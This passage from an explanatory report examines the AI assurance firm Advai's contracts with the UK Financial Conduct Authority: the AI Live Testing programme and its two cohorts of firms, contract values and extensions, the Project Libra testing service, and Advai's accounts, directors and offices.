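The programme tests whole AI systems, which Towers distinguishes from the models inside them. His definition of a system includes the model, the setting in which the firm uses it, the controls on its inputs and outputs, the role of human staff, and the methods of evaluation. In the FCA's view, nobody can judge a model's risks without knowing what a firm is using it for.

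Suppose a lender uses a language model to suggest repayment plans to customers in debt. The model may do the arithmetic correctly and still suggest a plan that a customer cannot afford, because the lender's database holds last year's salary. Testers would miss this problem if they tested only the model. To find it, they could test the whole system by changing the income records and measuring how often an unaffordable plan gets past the checks and staff meant to stop it.

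This is a wider job than most of Advai's earlier work, which involved looking for inputs that make a model fail. The method partly carries over, since out-of-date income data is also a bad input. But deciding whether a repayment plan treats a customer fairly requires knowledge of financial rules, and the FCA provides that part of the support.

The FCA chooses the participants and oversees the tests, while Advai's contract is for "AI assurance consultancy expertise". None of the published notices gives Advai power to approve a product or enforce a rule. There is also no special AI licence for Advai to grant, because the FCA has said it will avoid extra regulations for AI and rely on its existing ones.

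In its November 2025 announcement, Advai called its role "pivotal" and said it would be "instrumental in shaping the future of responsible AI in financial services". The tasks it listed were more modest: to study how firms develop and test AI, identify what works and what gets in the way, and help define good practice. Advai may well influence what the FCA regards as good testing, but the FCA decides what to adopt.

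Advai sells assurance to financial firms, and through the programme it sees how a group of possible customers build and check their AI. The FCA recorded that it had prepared a conflicts assessment for the contract. UK procurement law requires one for contracts like this, so its existence does not point to a particular problem. The FCA has not published the assessment or stated in the notices whether Advai may sell its services to participants.

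### The firms and what they are testing

In its feedback statement of September 2025, the FCA planned two cohorts of roughly five to ten firms each and kept applications for the first open until 15 September. It accepted seven firms, and work with them began in October.

The seven were Gain Credit, Homeprotect, NatWest, Monzo, Santander, Scottish Widows and Snorkl. Many of their projects deal directly with the public. The FCA says these include AI that helps resolve debts, gives financial advice, handles complaints or helps people decide how much to spend and save.

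Eight firms joined the second cohort, which began testing in April 2026: Aereve, Barclays, Coadjute, Experian, GoCardless, Palindrome, Scottish Widows and UBS. The FCA called them "eight new firms", but Scottish Widows, part of Lloyds Banking Group, was also in the first cohort. The programme has therefore taken in 14 different firms.

The newer projects include some services for other businesses as well as for consumers. Firms are testing AI for:

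- targeted support for people making investments
- explanations of consumers' credit scores
- "agentic" payments, in which software acts for a customer and makes the payment itself
- detection of money laundering
- Know Your Customer checks, in which a firm confirms who its customers are

Money-laundering detectors and payment agents need different tests. A detector can miss a crime or flag an innocent customer, so a tester can count both errors, much as in Advai's work on facial verification. With a payment agent, the tester also has to check what the software does over several steps and whether someone can trick it into paying the wrong person. Some firms are using small language models, and others "neurosymbolic" AI, which combines neural networks with explicit logical rules. Neither the FCA nor Advai has published test results for any named firm.

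### The extension and the good practice paper

The second cohort's tests run to the end of 2026, well after Advai's contract was originally due to end. The FCA amended the contract on 15 May 2026, using the three-month option to extend it to 18 September 2026 and raising its value to £374,080 before VAT, according to the official procurement record (Cabinet Office, 2026). The increase of £93,520 is exactly one third of the original price, so Advai's monthly price is unchanged.

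The new total is also within £1,000 of the £375,000 that the FCA estimated in its tender. Estimates in UK tenders normally include optional extensions, so Advai's original price of £280,560, about 25% below the estimate, was probably close to what the FCA had expected to pay rather than a discount.

The amended contract could run until 29 January 2027 at the latest, which would cover the rest of the testing. But the record, which goes up to 29 May 2026, contains no decision to extend the services beyond 18 September, and no later notice or replacement contract has been found. The FCA may have extended the work but not yet published a notice, or it may be running the final months of testing without Advai.

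On 19 October 2026 the FCA published the report on good and poor practice that it had promised when it announced the second cohort. The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026) draws on examples from its supervision of firms, its contact with the industry and its AI Lab, which includes AI Live Testing. LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026), a summary from the law firm Latham & Watkins, describes the report as helping firms apply existing rules to AI. Prickett's *UK FCA publishes report on good and bad uses of AI* (2026) reports that the regulator urged firms to focus on resilience and consumer outcomes.

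The FCA's short description of the paper does not mention Advai. Advai may still have worked on it, because the tender made contributing to publications part of the supplier's job. The paper came out while the second cohort was still testing, so it could not include final results. Those should appear in an evaluation report that the FCA has scheduled for the first quarter of 2027.

### Testing the FCA's own system

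Advai has another contract with the FCA that has attracted less attention and may be worth more. The *Project Libra* entry in Stotles, a commercial database of public contracts, lists a £447,620.40 award to Advai for testing a system that the FCA itself is building. The entry does not describe what the system does.

The FCA wanted "testing-as-a-service", with Advai's platform connected directly to the new system so that tests can run repeatedly. Developers can start a light test at any time to check that a change has not made the system less stable. Full evaluations run on a regular cycle or on request. The FCA had already used the testing on a trial version and wanted it available throughout 2026. The £100,000 discovery contract of summer 2025 may have paid for that trial, though neither contract's description mentions the other.

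Advai has been trying to build a business in which customers pay for software that keeps testing their AI. Project Libra is closer to that model than AI Live Testing, in which the FCA mainly buys the time of Advai's experts.

The three FCA contracts total about £830,000 to £920,000 before VAT, depending on which published figures include the tax. The FCA is therefore a bigger source of known contract income for Advai than the two DASA awards of 2022/23, which totalled £610,849.

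### Staff and accounts

Advai is a small company. It filed its most recent accounts, for the year to 31 March 2025, on 29 September 2025, a week after signing the AI Live Testing contract. The figures below come from Endole, with the 2024 column calculated from the changes it reports.

| | March 2024 | March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 15 | 21 |
| Cash | £329,190 | £143,760 |
| Total assets | about £806,000 | about £1,174,000 |
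| Liabilities | £167,990 | £427,900 |
| Net assets | £638,120 | £746,480 |

Twenty-one is the better figure for the number of employees in the year to March 2025. CorpSignals gives 15, but this looks like the previous year's figure shown beside a newer balance sheet. The current assets it reports, £1,090,528, exceed the company's total assets in March 2024, so that number must come from the newer accounts. CorpSignals warns users that its data may be inaccurate.

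Advai's cash fell by 56% in the year. If CorpSignals has the total for current assets right, Advai had about £947,000 of them besides cash. These are things a company expects to turn into cash within a year, and in a consultancy they are often unpaid invoices and tax refunds. The fall may only mean that Advai was waiting for customers to pay, although its liabilities also more than doubled.

Advai's net assets (what it owns minus what it owes) rose by about £108,000. This does not prove that Advai made a profit, because it issued new shares in February 2025, and selling shares also raises net assets. Small companies can leave their profit and loss account out of their public filings, and Advai's turnover is not public.

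The original value of the AI Live Testing contract equals about 38% of Advai's net assets in March 2025, and the extended value about half, so the contract is large for a company of this size. How much of Advai's income comes from the FCA, and how much of the fee is left after costs, cannot be worked out from these figures. Net assets are also a total on one day, while the contract pays for work over several months.

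Assuming each employee costs Advai £70,000 a year, 21 people would cost £1.47 million a year, and the contract's original £280,560 would pay for about five of them for nine months. The contract could therefore support a good-sized team, but Advai would need several others like it to cover its payroll. The FCA also pays monthly in arrears, so Advai has to cover each month's wages before the money arrives.

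That other work includes the Ministry of Defence's data science contract, which dates from December 2025. In April 2026 Advai also won a place on a Met Office framework for applying weather and climate science. Stotles' *Framework for Applied Science Technology and Engineering Requirements* lists Advai as the current supplier beside a value of £57 million. That is the most the Met Office can spend with all the framework's suppliers combined, over a maximum of eight years. A place on the framework lets Advai compete for orders but doesn't guarantee any income.

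None of these contracts had begun when the last accounts closed. The accounts for the year to March 2026, due by 31 December 2026, will be the first to cover any of the FCA work.

### Shares and directors

Advai issued new shares twice in 2025, on 6 February and 24 July. Endole's list of filings does not include the number of shares, the price or the buyers' names. A company may issue shares to reward staff as well as to raise money from investors, so the two entries alone do not show that Advai raised investment. After both issues, the founders were still the company's only controllers.

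Jonathan Luff joined the founders on the board on 6 October 2022, according to Companies House, and left on 4 December 2025. Since then Sully and Jefferson have again been the only directors. There is no public explanation for Luff's departure, and the form that companies file when a director leaves has no place for one.

Endole links Luff to four other companies, including Cylon Limited and Cylon Investments Ltd. Cylon Investments appears from its name to be an investment business, but sharing a director with Advai does not mean it invested in Advai.

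### Offices

Advai's registered office has been at 20-22 Wenlock Road, in the London borough of Hackney, since the company was incorporated. A registered office is where a company receives official post, and its staff may work elsewhere. CorpSignals counted 25,819 companies at the address and concluded that it was probably a virtual office. The FCA's contract notices also list this address, but it comes from the company's registration details.

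An exhibitor listing gives a different address, Vox Studios in south London. That is a more plausible workplace for about 20 people than a mailing address. However, exhibitors supply these details themselves, and the listing does not show how much space Advai has there or how long it has used it. The official filings and contract notices do not mention any other office.
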